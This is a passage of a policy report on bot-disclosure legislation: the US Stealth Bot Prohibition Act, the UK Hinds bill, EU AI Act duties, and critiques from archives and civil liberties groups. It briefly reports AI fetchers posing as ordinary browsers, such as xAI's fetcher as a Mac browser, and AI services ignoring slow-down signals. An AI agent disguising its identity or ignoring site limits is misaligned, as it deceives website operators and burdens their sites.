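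The archive's crawler shows how an operator could break the law without hiding its identity. The crawler gives the archive's name but not its purpose in collecting the pages, perhaps because that seems obvious. If the crawler then slows down a small site with heavy traffic, the archive has violated the burden clause. Adding "preservation and public access" to each request might solve the problem. An archive whose collections AI developers use would have to consider whether it must disclose that use too, although the word "proposed" suggests that the bill concerns the archive's own plans.

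A non-profit archive might face a greater legal risk from a state than from the FTC. The bill gives the FTC the same jurisdiction it has under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which generally does not cover true non-profit organisations. But the bill also lets the FTC sue "any person", so the archive could not be certain it was exempt.

### One violation or 10,000

The bill does not explain what counts as one violation. If a scraper posing as Chrome requests 10,000 pages from a newspaper over 20 days, the highest possible penalty depends on what the court counts:

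| Unit | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole operation | 1 | $53,000 |
| Each day | 20 | $1.06 million |
| Each page request | 10,000 | $530 million |

The two clauses suggest different ways of counting violations. The burden clause forbids deploying a stealth bot, which a scraper arguably does only once, however many pages the bot takes. The disguise clause forbids misrepresenting the bot, which the scraper does in every request. There is also some support for counting by day, because the House bill incorporates the applicable parts of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which treats each day of certain continuing violations as a separate violation. Bloomberg Government reported that New York's bill sets a daily maximum, which makes it somewhat clearer on this point.

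These are only maximums, and a judge would be unlikely to impose $530 million for copying 10,000 articles. But an operator's lawyers would have to take the figure seriously when deciding whether to settle. SerpApi made a similar calculation in contesting Google's suit and arrived at trillions of dollars.

Even the lowest count of violations would bring a severe penalty for a small scraper. At $22.50 per 1,000 pages, the highest price TollBit found, 10,000 pages would bring in $225. A $53,000 penalty is about 235 times as much, so the job would be worth the risk only if the scraper's operator put the chance of such a penalty below about 0.4%. An operator who expects not to be traced may well put it that low. For a large AI developer, $53,000 is a trivial expense but $530 million is not, so the method of counting matters far more.

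### The campaign in Washington

The bill's first supporters were mostly large publishers. *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Lee's office, lists 13 supporters, including the New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast, Axel Springer's American business and the conservative broadcaster Newsmax. It also lists Reddit, which is not a news publisher but sells access to its users' posts and is suing scrapers. Foushee's office adds ASCRL, which collects licence fees for visual artists, and Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures. Many of these organisations disagree about politics, but all stand to gain when AI companies pay for content. None of the largest AI developers appears on either list.

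Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, said he wanted to ensure that "AI does not stand for Abomination Incorporated". Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance said in the Alliance's July announcement, "We are drowning in bot traffic", and that the traffic made it harder for publishers to serve their readers.

Publishers can also campaign on their own pages, which few other industries can do. The Alliance prepared a sample editorial, talking points, a fact sheet and a social media kit, and asked publishers to print the editorial and urge their representatives to co-sponsor the bill. *Stop the Bad Bots*, an op-ed in the San Saba News, a local Texas paper, made much the same case. It overstated the bill's support when it claimed that backing in Congress was already wide and came from both parties. The three original sponsors did come from both parties, but the House has 435 members.

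The Alliance organised a trip to Washington around the bill for the end of September, and more than 300 news publishers planned to take part, Guaglione reported. They included Roger Lynch of Condé Nast, Mike Reed of USA Today Co and Debi Chirichella, president of Hearst Magazines and chair of the Alliance's board. Smaller and regional papers had representatives too. Pat Dorsey, publisher of the Santa Fe New Mexican, and Alan Fisco, chief executive of the Seattle Times, lead America's Newspapers, a trade association that was helping to host the event.

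The visit began with a dinner on Monday 28 September. Attendees planned to meet senators, other members of Congress and their staff on Tuesday, and the two associations planned to host a day of talks for publishers and legislators on Wednesday. The Alliance has organised a similar trip every year for some time, so attendance is not a reliable measure of enthusiasm for the bill, but the focus on undeclared bots was new.

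The executives mainly argued that publishers struggle to block bots they cannot identify. Reed called the bill "a meaningful step toward greater transparency", but said that publishers deserved attribution, control and fair compensation. The bill would give publishers more control if they used the disclosures to refuse bots, but it does not require attribution or payment.

The San Saba op-ed also says that many of the "bad bots" come from "China or other countries". That claim could appeal to legislators who worry about national security but care little about newspapers' licence fees. It is hard to check because an operator anywhere can rent a Chinese or American IP address. If hostile governments do run some of the bots, they are the operators least likely to obey an American disclosure law.

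### The Senate bill

On 18 November, Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Wicker presented the bill as a way to confront the "illegal and deceptive use of internet bots" that threatens Americans' intellectual property.

The House bill's text has a different emphasis and does not mention intellectual property. A declared bot could copy a whole newspaper without violating the bill. A stealth bot could violate it by overloading a site that held only public-domain government reports. By calling the bots illegal, Wicker also assumed part of what the campaign was trying to achieve. Publishers wanted a new law because older ones had not reliably stopped such bots.

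A letter signed by 131 organisations, many more than the 13 on Lee's list in July, accompanied the Senate bill. The signatories included news publishers, other content businesses and technology companies from "dozens of US states and countries", according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* reports that the signatories thanked Wicker and Luján and called on other senators to co-sponsor the bill. The letter is better evidence of how well the Alliance had organised the industries that want the bill than of support in the Senate, where 98 members had not yet sponsored it on the day it was introduced.

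Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, say the Senate bill would require bots to identify themselves so that websites can block bad ones more easily. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the bill. Supporters summarised the House bill in the same way, but the two texts may still differ. A Senate bill with a general duty to identify and no burden clause would be much stricter than Lee's House bill. Such a duty would outlaw the commuter's timetable bot, for instance, which the House text allows. A change to the disguise clause would matter most to makers of AI agents, and a right for publishers to sue would matter most to publishers.

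The House and Senate would have to pass identical text before either version could go to the president.

### What happens in January 2027

Neither bill appears to have reached a vote by early December. As of 23 September, the House bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee two months earlier, according to Brown. It was still with the committee a week later, when Stan reported on the Washington trip. A committee can hold a bill indefinitely, and most bills never get past this stage.

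The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 46 days after Wicker and Luján introduced the Senate bill. Any bill that has not passed both houses by then dies. Congress could still pass the Act in December by attaching it to a larger bill, as it often does with small measures at the end of a session, but the sponsors do not appear to have announced such a plan.

If the bills die, members of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text as early as the first day. It would get a new number and go back to committee, and previous co-sponsors would have to sign on again. The Alliance could ask for changes before anyone reintroduced it. The option to reintroduce helps explain the late start in the Senate, which gives the campaign a sponsor from each party there before the next Congress begins.

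## Britain and the European Union, June to December 2026

In Britain the campaign depends on a bill from one opposition MP. Damian Hinds, a Conservative and former minister, presented the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill to the House of Commons on 17 June 2026, less than two weeks after New York's legislature passed its own bill. Hinds worked on it with the News Media Association (NMA), which represents about 900 British news titles. The bill would require bots to identify themselves and, apparently, their operators to register. It has little chance of becoming law without the government's support, which publishers do not appear to have won. The European Union already has laws on AI and copyright that publishers can use, and in October they asked Brussels mainly for measures other than bot identification.

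### What a bot would have to declare

According to Tobitt, a bot visiting a UK website would have to declare who operates it, how to contact that operator, and what the content will be used for, such as search indexing or AI training. Neither American bill requires contact details. Contact details would help a publisher send an invoice or a complaint, and would make it harder for a scraper's operator to stay anonymous behind a name such as PageTool/1.0.

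The bill's contents are hard to state more exactly because for months nobody outside the campaign could read it. The text was still unpublished in July, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Bots*. That is common for this kind of bill, since MPs often publish the text only shortly before the first debate. Until then, the best official guide is the long title, a sentence that sets the limits of what a bill may contain. UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) says the bill covers "the registration of operators of specified automated online software" and duties on those operators, including when their software accesses material that other people have published.

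The word "specified" could avoid a problem in the American bills, whose definitions of a bot, read literally, cover an ordinary copy of Chrome. The British bill or later regulations could list the kinds of software that count and leave out browsers. But if ministers write the list, they could also add to it later without a new Act, so operators might not be able to tell from the bill whether their software will be covered.

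Registration is the more surprising part, because Hinds and the NMA have presented the bill as a simple duty to tell a website who you are, and neither Hinds's article about it nor the NMA's announcement mentions a register. With a register, Example AI would file its details, perhaps including the IP addresses that ExampleBot uses, once with some public body. A newspaper that received a request from ExampleBot could then check the address against the entry. Google and OpenAI already publish lists that allow this for their own bots, but many operators don't, and a small newspaper has to find each list separately, whereas a register could put them all in one place.

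A register would help less against a bot that poses as Chrome, because the newspaper would have no reason to look it up. The bot's operator would be breaking the law by failing to register the bot and by hiding its name, but the newspaper would still have to detect it.

Someone would have to keep the register and punish operators that failed to register. Neither Hinds's article nor the NMA's announcement mentions a regulator, a penalty or a right for publishers to sue, so it is impossible to tell whether the British bill would be stricter than New York's, with its fines of up to $15,000 a day, or effectively voluntary.

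The bill's supporters also describe its scope in different ways. The NMA's description, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*, covers operators of bots that "systematically access and copy content from UK websites". An AI agent that compares three subscription prices for a reader is probably not doing so systematically. ChatGPT-User is harder to classify, because it fetches about a page for each question but a vast number of pages in total. A court would have to decide whether to consider each visit separately or all of them together.

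"UK websites" also needs a definition. The Guardian is a British newspaper with a .com address and many American readers, and network companies may deliver its pages from servers in dozens of countries. The law could define a UK website by where its publisher is based, where its server is or where its readers are. Using the publisher's location would be simplest for the Guardian. A foreign operator would find it easier to apply a test based on web addresses ending in .uk, but that would exclude the Guardian and the Financial Times.

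### Hinds's case for the bill

In *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses*, written for Parliament's magazine The House in August 2026, Hinds compared bots to unmarked vans whose drivers break into a warehouse every day and empty the shelves. The comparison fits a scraper that gets behind a paywall better than one that reads a free article, which requires no break-in and is still there afterwards.

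Much of the article is about industries other than news. Hinds describes bots that collect prices from online shops so often that the sites crash, and bots that put flights in their baskets without buying them, which keeps real customers from booking. These examples widen the bill's appeal beyond publishers, but the airline bots may not be covered. Hinds says the duty would apply to a bot that "accesses and copies content", and a bot that blocks airline seats may copy almost nothing.

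Retailers suffer from bots that track their prices, but they also pay scraping companies to track their competitors' prices. Under a disclosure duty, retailers could identify and refuse each other's bots, so the NMA can't assume that the industry will want one.

Hinds also argues that website owners should have the same control over who comes in as high-street shopkeepers have. Shops do not normally ask customers for their name and purpose at the door, though, and a rival's employee can walk in and read the price labels. The shopkeeper's main advantage is that they can recognise a troublesome visitor who comes back, which a website cannot do when a bot changes its IP address and user-agent string between visits.

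Hinds misstated a figure from the NMA by claiming that website owners cannot identify or verify 99% of the bots that try to visit. The NMA's announcement, carried in InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*, gives 99% as the share of bot traffic that is "unwanted or unverifiable". The figure appears to be Fastly's, which also counts bots that owners can identify but don't want.

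The NMA adds that AI bot traffic rose by 300% in 2025, to four times its earlier level, and that traffic from AI agents rose by almost 8,000%, to about 81 times its earlier level. The announcement does not give the starting levels or say who measured the traffic. If agents had made one visit in 100,000 at the start of the year, they would still have made fewer than one in a thousand at the end. The increases also include bots that give their names.

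Hinds argues more convincingly that owners who can't tell bots apart are tempted to block everything that isn't human, so honest operators suffer for the behaviour of dishonest ones. The bill, Hinds writes, would make openness "the best route to access". At present it seems close to the worst, as Chen, Chen and Karray found that sites refuse AI bots' names far more often than a browser's. A law might change this if hidden traffic fell enough for owners to relax their general blocks. Search engines and archives could then gain from being recognised. An AI developer that wants articles for training would gain much less, because publishers want to recognise its bot in order to refuse it or charge it.

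### Why the bill needs the government

Private Members' Bills come from MPs who are not ministers. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and these bills compete for a small number of Fridays. There were 13 in the session that began in 2024, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024). MPs enter a ballot for the best places, and 20 won one that year, according to the Hansard Society. Hinds's bill is a ballot bill, so it has priority over most others. The rest seldom get any further unless they are high on the day's list or nobody objects to them, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

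Even a ballot bill is easy to stop. Its second reading, the first debate on its principles, takes place on a Friday, when debate ends at 2.30 pm. Opponents can keep talking until then. To cut them off, supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate, on a day when many MPs are in their constituencies. If an earlier bill has used up the time, a clerk reads out the titles of those still waiting, and a single shout of "Object" stops each one. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows this happening to bills on ticket sales, peat, women's pensions and stolen tools. All four were put off to later Fridays, when they could be blocked again in the same way.

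A government that supports a bill can bring its own MPs in to vote, help with the drafting and find extra time. If it dislikes the bill, one of its whips, the MPs who manage party discipline, can shout "object" to hold it up. The public register of bot operators in Hinds's bill would give ministers another way to delay it. The register would probably cost money to run, and only a minister can propose the motion that authorises a bill's public spending. The government could delay the bill by not proposing that motion, without having to vote against it.

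Tobitt wrote in June that Hinds's bill was unlikely to become law without government support but could influence other legislation. Burnham could also introduce a similar government bill. That would be better for publishers than Hinds's bill narrowly passing, because a government bill would have parliamentary time, professional drafting and a regulator that ministers had agreed to fund. Hinds's bill may therefore be useful even if it fails, because it could get ministers to take a position.

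### The letter to Andy Burnham

The second reading was scheduled for Friday 16 October, according to UK Parliament's record. By that day the newspapers had appealed directly to Burnham in a letter. The signatories included the chief executives of Guardian Media Group, the Daily Mail and the Financial Times, the publishers of The Times and The Sun, and the editors of The Daily Telegraph, the Daily and Sunday Express and Scotland's Daily Record. Leaders of technology businesses also signed. These newspapers seldom agree on politics, which makes the letter harder for a prime minister to dismiss as partisan. Their agreement is less surprising commercially, because they all sell journalism. The Times and The Sun belong to News Corp, which also supports the House bill in Washington.

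The letter's signatories complained that the debate about AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" while unidentifiable bots are already taking content, imposing costs and weakening the market for trusted information. They linked journalism to the country's "epistemic security", roughly the public's ability to find out what is true, and told Burnham that "what is missing is a decision to act".

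The government had set out its own priorities on 12 October in a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The statement listed fraud with deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI agents that might act beyond their instructions. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that the government would use advanced AI in its cyber defences, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how a cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services. Publishers were trying to add their request to an agenda that was mostly about security, and the phrase "epistemic security" looks like an attempt to make it fit.

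They could have made a more practical link. If an AI agent misbehaved across many websites, those websites and Narayan's new team would want to know quickly who was running it. Requiring agents to state their operator's name and contact details would help, even if it never earned newspapers any money. The rule would only help with agents whose makers obeyed it, but Narayan's worry is partly about well-known companies' products behaving in ways the companies did not intend.

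It is unclear whether MPs gave the bill its second reading on 16 October. Tobitt's report, published that afternoon, said only that the bill was "due" for it. The newspapers that wrote to Burnham would surely have reported the bill's approval, so it more likely ran out of time or met an objection. The government does not appear to have answered their letter publicly or said whether it supports the bill. Pinsent Masons had asked the technology department about its position in June.

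### The government's earlier position on AI and copyright

In 2025 members of the House of Lords tried to use a data bill to make AI developers reveal which copyright works they use. According to Pinsent Masons, the government defeated them but had to promise reports on AI and copyright. In January 2026 the ministers Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy admitted to a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found "workable" ways to show what developers train on and let rightsholders opt out. The government published its reports in March and decided not to change copyright law immediately. It said it would collect more evidence, keep licensing under review and support tools and standards developed by industry, including those that control access to works.

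The last of those commitments gives ministers an easy reply to Hinds, which is that industry is already working on ways for bots to identify themselves and a law would be premature. Publishers could answer that a voluntary standard will mostly attract operators that already behave well. They could also point out that the government could support Hinds's bill without reopening the copyright argument it has been trying to postpone, because the press release that Wiggin quotes says the bill would not "change copyright law".

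In practice the two subjects are hard to separate. American developers can declare that they are collecting text for training and still rely on fair use. Britain has no equally broad defence, and its exception for computer analysis of copyright works covers only non-commercial research. A company that declared "commercial model training" while copying articles in Britain would supply some of the evidence against itself. The declaration would be less risky if the company made the copies on servers abroad, because publishers might then have no claim in a British court. Either way, stating their purpose is riskier for operators than Hinds's description of the bill as "basic transparency" suggests.

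Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought that better information about scraping would help the government gather its evidence. But she thought publishers' underlying problem would remain until copyright law was clear and workable licensing arrangements existed. Her colleague Gill Dennis doubted the duty would be easy to enforce against operators abroad, and warned that publishers might carry much of the burden while the worst offenders escaped enforcement.

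### Google's crawler and the competition regulators

For many publishers, the most troublesome bot is Google's search crawler, Googlebot, which already identifies itself. Google may use the pages it collects for both ordinary search results and AI answers, and publishers can't realistically block it. A law requiring Google to disclose both purposes would give publishers no new information.

The British competition regulator has dealt with this by regulating how the pages are used instead. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers withdraw from its AI search features without harming their ordinary rankings. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google announced such an option the same day and made it available worldwide. The NMA had welcomed the requirement when the regulator proposed it.

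The order gives publishers a choice that Hinds's bill would not, but it applies only to Google. The regulator can impose such requirements only on companies it has found to hold a powerful and lasting position in a digital market, a test that a scraping company with a few dozen employees will never meet. The order also doesn't cover a company such as SerpApi, which copies Google's results from outside. A publisher could therefore withdraw from Google's AI answers and still find its articles in another company's, supplied by a bot that didn't identify itself.

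The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content under EU competition law since 9 December 2025. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc writes that a newspaper that stays in may lose clicks because the AI summary answers readers' questions, while one that opts out may lose its place in the part of the results page that people increasingly see first. The Commission's decision could affect some publishers' traffic more than any rule about bot identity.

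### What EU law requires of AI developers

By default, EU copyright law permits the copying that publishers complain about. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data, even for commercial purposes. Rightsholders can withdraw this permission by reserving the use, and for material on the web the reservation should be machine-readable. Publishers call this the opt-out, and many use robots.txt to express it. They can't opt out of a separate exception for research organisations and cultural institutions.

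A bot can respect an opt-out without identifying itself, by reading the file and following its rules. But a publisher that wants to bar some bots and admit others needs their names to write those rules. The opt-out therefore works best when bots have known, stable names, which the directive does not require.

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the original timetable, it could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

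The Commission's template for the summary comes closest to what the publishers are campaigning for. A developer has to name the crawlers it used, explain their purpose and describe how they behaved, for instance whether they followed robots.txt. It also has to list the domains it took the most content from, normally the top 10%.

This information is useful to a publisher, but it comes late. Suppose Example AI collects a newspaper's archive in March and releases its model in November. The summary might show that ExampleBot gathered pages from the newspaper's site, but by then training has finished and the newspaper can no longer refuse the crawler's requests. If Example AI also ran a crawler under Chrome's name and left it out of the summary, nothing in the newspaper's logs would reveal the omission. A local paper outside the top 10% might not appear in the summary.

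A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Developers that accept its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers, to notify rightsholders when that information changes, and to provide a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

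xAI's absence is interesting because Chen, Canini and colleagues found its fetcher posing as an ordinary browser on a Mac. Signing might not have made any difference to that fetcher, though. The promises about crawlers concern the collection of training data, and the researchers observed pages being fetched to answer users' questions.

None of these rules obliges a bot to give its name when it requests a page:

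| EU rule | Who has to follow it | What a publisher learns about a bot | Must the bot name itself to the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright opt-out | Anyone relying on the general mining exception | Nothing | No |
| AI Act copyright policy | Developers of general-purpose models | Possibly how the developer treats opt-outs | No |
| AI Act training summary | The same developers | Crawler names and main websites, after the crawl | No |
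| Code of practice | Developers that accept the copyright chapter | Published details of training crawlers | Not expressly |

The code comes nearest to requiring crawlers to identify themselves, because it relies on the robots.txt standard, which recommends but does not require that they do so. Example AI could publish a page about ExampleBot, have its training crawler identify itself as Chrome, and have it avoid every site that bars ExampleBot. The page would arguably be misleading, which might breach the promise to inform rightsholders, but the crawler would still have obeyed robots.txt.

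The AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. This rule protects human users. It does not require an AI system to identify itself to a newspaper's server, so it does not meet the publishers' demand.

Third-party scrapers are the largest gap. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that develop models, not on those that only copy articles and sell them. These scrapers must still respect copyright, including opt-outs if they rely on the mining exception, but they don't have to publish a summary or name their crawlers. A developer that buys the articles must account for them in its own summary, but in less detail than pages it crawled itself. A disclosure duty on every operator would cover scrapers directly, which is the strongest reason for European publishers to want one on top of existing law.

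### What publishers asked the EU for in October

On 9 October more than 150 book publishers called on the EU to make AI developers disclose which works they train on. The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the account to the German book trade association. The signatories said developers could identify the works but chose not to, and often ignored explicit prohibitions. Without a full list, a publisher can't prove that anyone copied its books, and most publishers can't afford to gather evidence and fight a multinational company in court for years.

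This demand concerns the contents of a training collection, whereas Hinds's bill concerns visits to a website. The contents matter more to book publishers, because their books are mostly not on open web pages, and the copies that Anthropic was sued over in the United States came from pirate collections. If a developer's bot downloads a novel from a pirate site, the novel's publisher never sees the request, even if the bot gives its full name and purpose. A list of titles would reveal the copying however it happened. The AI Act's summary describes collections and websites, but not individual books.

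News publishers have more use for both kinds of disclosure. A list of training works would show a newspaper that a developer had used its articles, but not which bot had collected them. It would also leave out articles fetched only to answer users' questions. A bot's declaration would cover visits to fetch those articles, but not articles the developer bought from someone else.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, the European Publishers Council asked the Commission to stop Meta's revised crawling terms before they took effect on 20 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*. Meta had removed the word "train" from its terms, but the council argued that this did not rule out training, fine-tuning or AI-generated answers. The publishers knew who was running the crawler. They objected that Meta's description of its purpose left the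 company free to do almost anything with the pages, and they would have the same complaint under a disclosure law that accepted vague purposes.

The European Publishers Council was also one of seven trade bodies, five European and two Canadian, that announced a coalition on 26 October, before EU and Canadian leaders met in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. The coalition said it spoke for "thousands of trusted news and magazine titles" and called AI summaries in search engines the most immediate challenge they faced. According to Rijo, it wanted rules that would let publishers control and monitor AI companies' use of their articles and be paid for it. It asked the leaders to include in their joint declaration a "firm commitment to framework conditions" supporting independent media and professional journalism.

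The requested joint declaration would be a political promise and would not by itself bind an AI company. Rijo points out that the statement contained no draft legal text, gave no figures on lost traffic or revenue, and named no technology company. A government could agree to "framework conditions" without deciding whether they include a disclosure duty, an obligation to pay or a subsidy for newspapers.

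Some of the same groups have been much more specific elsewhere, which suggests that the vagueness was due to the occasion. The European Publishers Council and the German rights organisation Corint Media made their complaint before the Commission began investigating Google. In July the French competition authority ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with publishers and hand over data on payments within 15 days, after a complaint from a French press alliance that belongs to the coalition. The alliance complained to the same authority about Google on 11 August, 20 days after Google switched on its AI summaries in France. In these cases, publishers are seeking payment and control directly from companies they can already identify. Because European publishers can bring such cases, they have had less reason than American ones to make bot identity their main demand.

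The coalition also backed a SPUR telemetry standard for automatic reports on how AI systems use publishers' content. Press Gazette's *UK news giants form NATO for news group to defend against AI* describes SPUR as an alliance of large British news companies. Jon Slade of the Financial Times, who later signed the letter to Burnham, had suggested "a kind of NATO for news" in 2025, complaining that each publisher was spending more every year "in just trying to hold stuff back".

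Reports of this kind could include the number of answers an AI company gives from a stored copy of an article, which a bot's declaration can't show. The publisher could base a fee on that number, but the AI company would have to supply it, and the publisher would need some way to audit it. Companies that already hide their scrapers' names are unlikely to report what they scrape.

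## Objections from archives, researchers and civil liberties groups

On 3 August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced that it had joined other civil society groups in asking Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill. The groups accept that AI scraping does damage. The Internet Archive (2026), a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages, complained that aggressive, anonymous bots burden it as well as publishers. But the groups object that disclosure laws would also force reporters, researchers and archivists to identify themselves, and some of them can't do their work if a website knows who they are.

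### The letter to Governor Hochul

Either 18 or 19 organisations signed the letter, including the Internet Archive. Alajaji and Noble, writing for EFF, refer to a group of 18 in their text but say in their headline that EFF joined 18 others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, hosts the letter on its website.

The letter's free-expression argument is that people should be able to read public pages with a bot, as they can with a browser, without telling the publisher who they are or why they are reading. Some would presumably drop a project rather than explain it to the publisher it concerns. The bill's subpoena adds to the risk because it would let a publisher unmask a bot's operator "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury", as EFF quotes the letter.

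The letter also describes the bill as "criminalizing automated access to the open web", which is an exaggeration. The bill imposes only civil penalties. It applies only to news sites, and an undeclared crawler violates it only if the crawling would burden the site or harm it economically.

The New York bill would not have affected two of the letter's main examples, because both are investigations of Amazon's shop, which is not a news source. The Markup, a non-profit news site, sent crawlers to Amazon that identified themselves as Firefox browsers, to see the search results a shopper would see. It found that Amazon tended to put its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with higher ratings. ProPublica, another non-profit newsroom, used a tool that simulated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers to more expensive products. Both examples are much better arguments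 against the federal bill, which Laurel Lee had introduced 11 days before EFF's announcement.

Privacy Badger, EFF's tool for blocking online trackers, is a more relevant example. Its crawlers look for trackers on websites without identifying themselves, and news sites are an obvious place to look. A newspaper might claim economic harm, blaming the tool for lost advertising income.

The complaint about the subpoena is stronger. A newspaper could use one to find out who was studying its corrections or its advertisers. Publishers can reply that they can't prove what an operator did until they know who it is. The legislature could partly satisfy both sides by requiring a sworn statement, with server logs, that a particular bot had strained the site or copied from it, and by letting the operator object before the network company hands over the name. American courts often ask for some evidence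 before letting a plaintiff unmask an anonymous critic online.

### Bailey and Vartanian on anonymity

*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) extended the argument to the federal bill in October. Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, argue that the bill targets anonymity when the real problem is abusive crawling. They write that a company can request pages 10,000 times a minute and still comply with the New York bill if it gives its name, while a journalist who investigates technology companies anonymously violates it.

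The critics are right about the company, which the federal bill would treat the same way, but wrong about the journalist. The technology companies' sites are mostly not news sources, and using an undeclared crawler is not enough for a violation. The critics also write that the federal bill would "force anyone accessing a website automatically to identify themselves", which omits the burden condition, as many of the bill's supporters do. They would probably reply that the condition is too vague to rely on. A newsroom's lawyer who can't tell what counts as a burden may advise reporters to identify themselves or drop the project.

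Their leading example is a Wall Street Journal investigation from 2022 that won a Pulitzer Prize. They say the Journal relied on scraping to analyse over 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior government employees, and found that nearly a quarter of officials had traded stock in industries their agencies regulated.

This is good evidence that journalists need scrapers, but weaker evidence that they need undeclared ones, because Bailey and Vartanian don't say that the Journal concealed its scraper. Even an undeclared script would probably have been safe, since at one file every 20 seconds it would have collected 31,000 files in about a week, which should not strain a government website. The Journal's owner, News Corp, supports the House bill, so its executives either don't expect the bill to endanger this kind of reporting or think the protection for their articles is worth the risk.

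Bailey and Vartanian argue more generally that identifying a crawler doesn't reduce the number of requests it sends or pay the publisher whose articles it takes. That is true, but a site can block a bot it can identify, and a regulator limiting how fast bots crawl would need to know whom to fine. A speed limit also wouldn't stop a scraper that took a month to copy a newspaper's whole archive.

EFF calls for "narrow technical solutions" to overaggressive crawling, but its announcement doesn't propose one. A technical signal to slow down already exists, but the AI services that Chen, Canini and colleagues tested ignored it. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the law can restrain abusive bots without first identifying them. The publishers have the stronger argument when it comes to commercial scrapers, but that doesn't mean everyone else who runs a bot should have to identify themselves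 too.

### Reporters investigating a website

The Markup had to hide its crawlers' identity because Amazon could otherwise have refused them or shown them different results. The crawlers would probably not have broken the federal bill's burden clause, because a few thousand searches would not strain Amazon's servers. Amazon might argue that fake shoppers distort the figures it uses to sell advertising, which could count as a burden on its commercial operation, but the effect would be tiny.

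The disguise clause is more dangerous because it has no harm condition. It would not have covered The Markup's original test, which apparently had nothing to do with generative AI. But a reporter might repeat the test on Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, using a script that poses as a customer and asks for advice 1,000 times. At least on a literal reading, that script is a bot disguised as a human "in connection with a generative AI model or service". The clause is meant to restrain AI companies, but it could protect their products from undercover testing.

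Supporters can point out that a company under investigation by a newsroom could not sue under either bill. It would have to persuade a regulator to act against the newsroom, and many regulators would refuse. That is some reassurance, but the federal bill lets hundreds of governments sue, and a newspaper would have to trust all of them, including any it was investigating.

Legislators could fix the problem with Rufus by limiting the disguise clause to bots that collect content to train a model or to supply its answers. That would still cover the scrapers the publishers complain about.

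### Web archives

According to Bailey and Vartanian, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved more than a trillion web pages, and its copies have served as evidence in hundreds of American court cases. An archive has less reason than an undercover reporter to conceal its name. The Internet Archive worries more that websites would use the information to block its crawler or retaliate in some other way. A news site that quietly rewrites its articles has a particular motive to block a crawler that preserves the old versions.

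Publishers can fairly reply that they are already allowed to refuse any crawler they recognise, and that wanting a record of the web doesn't entitle a library to copy their sites in secret. They also have reason to be wary of archives, because an AI company that a newspaper has turned away might find the same articles in an archive's copy.

The harm conditions in the New York bill protect archives less well than they protect reporters, because an archive copies far more pages and makes them available to others. A publisher could argue that those copies deprived the paper of subscribers or licence fees. If that argument succeeded, an archive that gave its name but failed to list every possible use of its copies might violate the bill.

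Legislators could fairly easily exempt archives and libraries from disclosure, because they are recognisable institutions and EU copyright law already makes an exception for them. But this exemption would only let an archive crawl anonymously. An archive that wanted to crawl under its own name without being blocked would need a right of access, which neither American bill contains and publishers would surely resist.

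The Internet Archive also objects that the New York bill covers only news sites, so it would not help Wikipedia and other reference sites that struggle with the same crawlers. The federal bill covers every website, which largely resolves this problem but would require archives to make disclosures on more sites.

### Academics who audit websites

A website may behave differently when it knows a researcher is watching, in which case the researcher doesn't measure its normal behavior. Chen, Chen and Karray had to send requests under names that were not their own to show that some sites alter or refuse pages for AI bots.

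Some of the publishers' evidence comes from similar tests, including TollBit's trial of scraping services that posed as browsers. The federal disguise clause has no exception for research, and a regulator could easily connect a study of AI scraping with generative AI. Nobody is likely to prosecute TollBit for tests that support the publishers' case, but a university whose findings weakened that case might worry more about prosecution.

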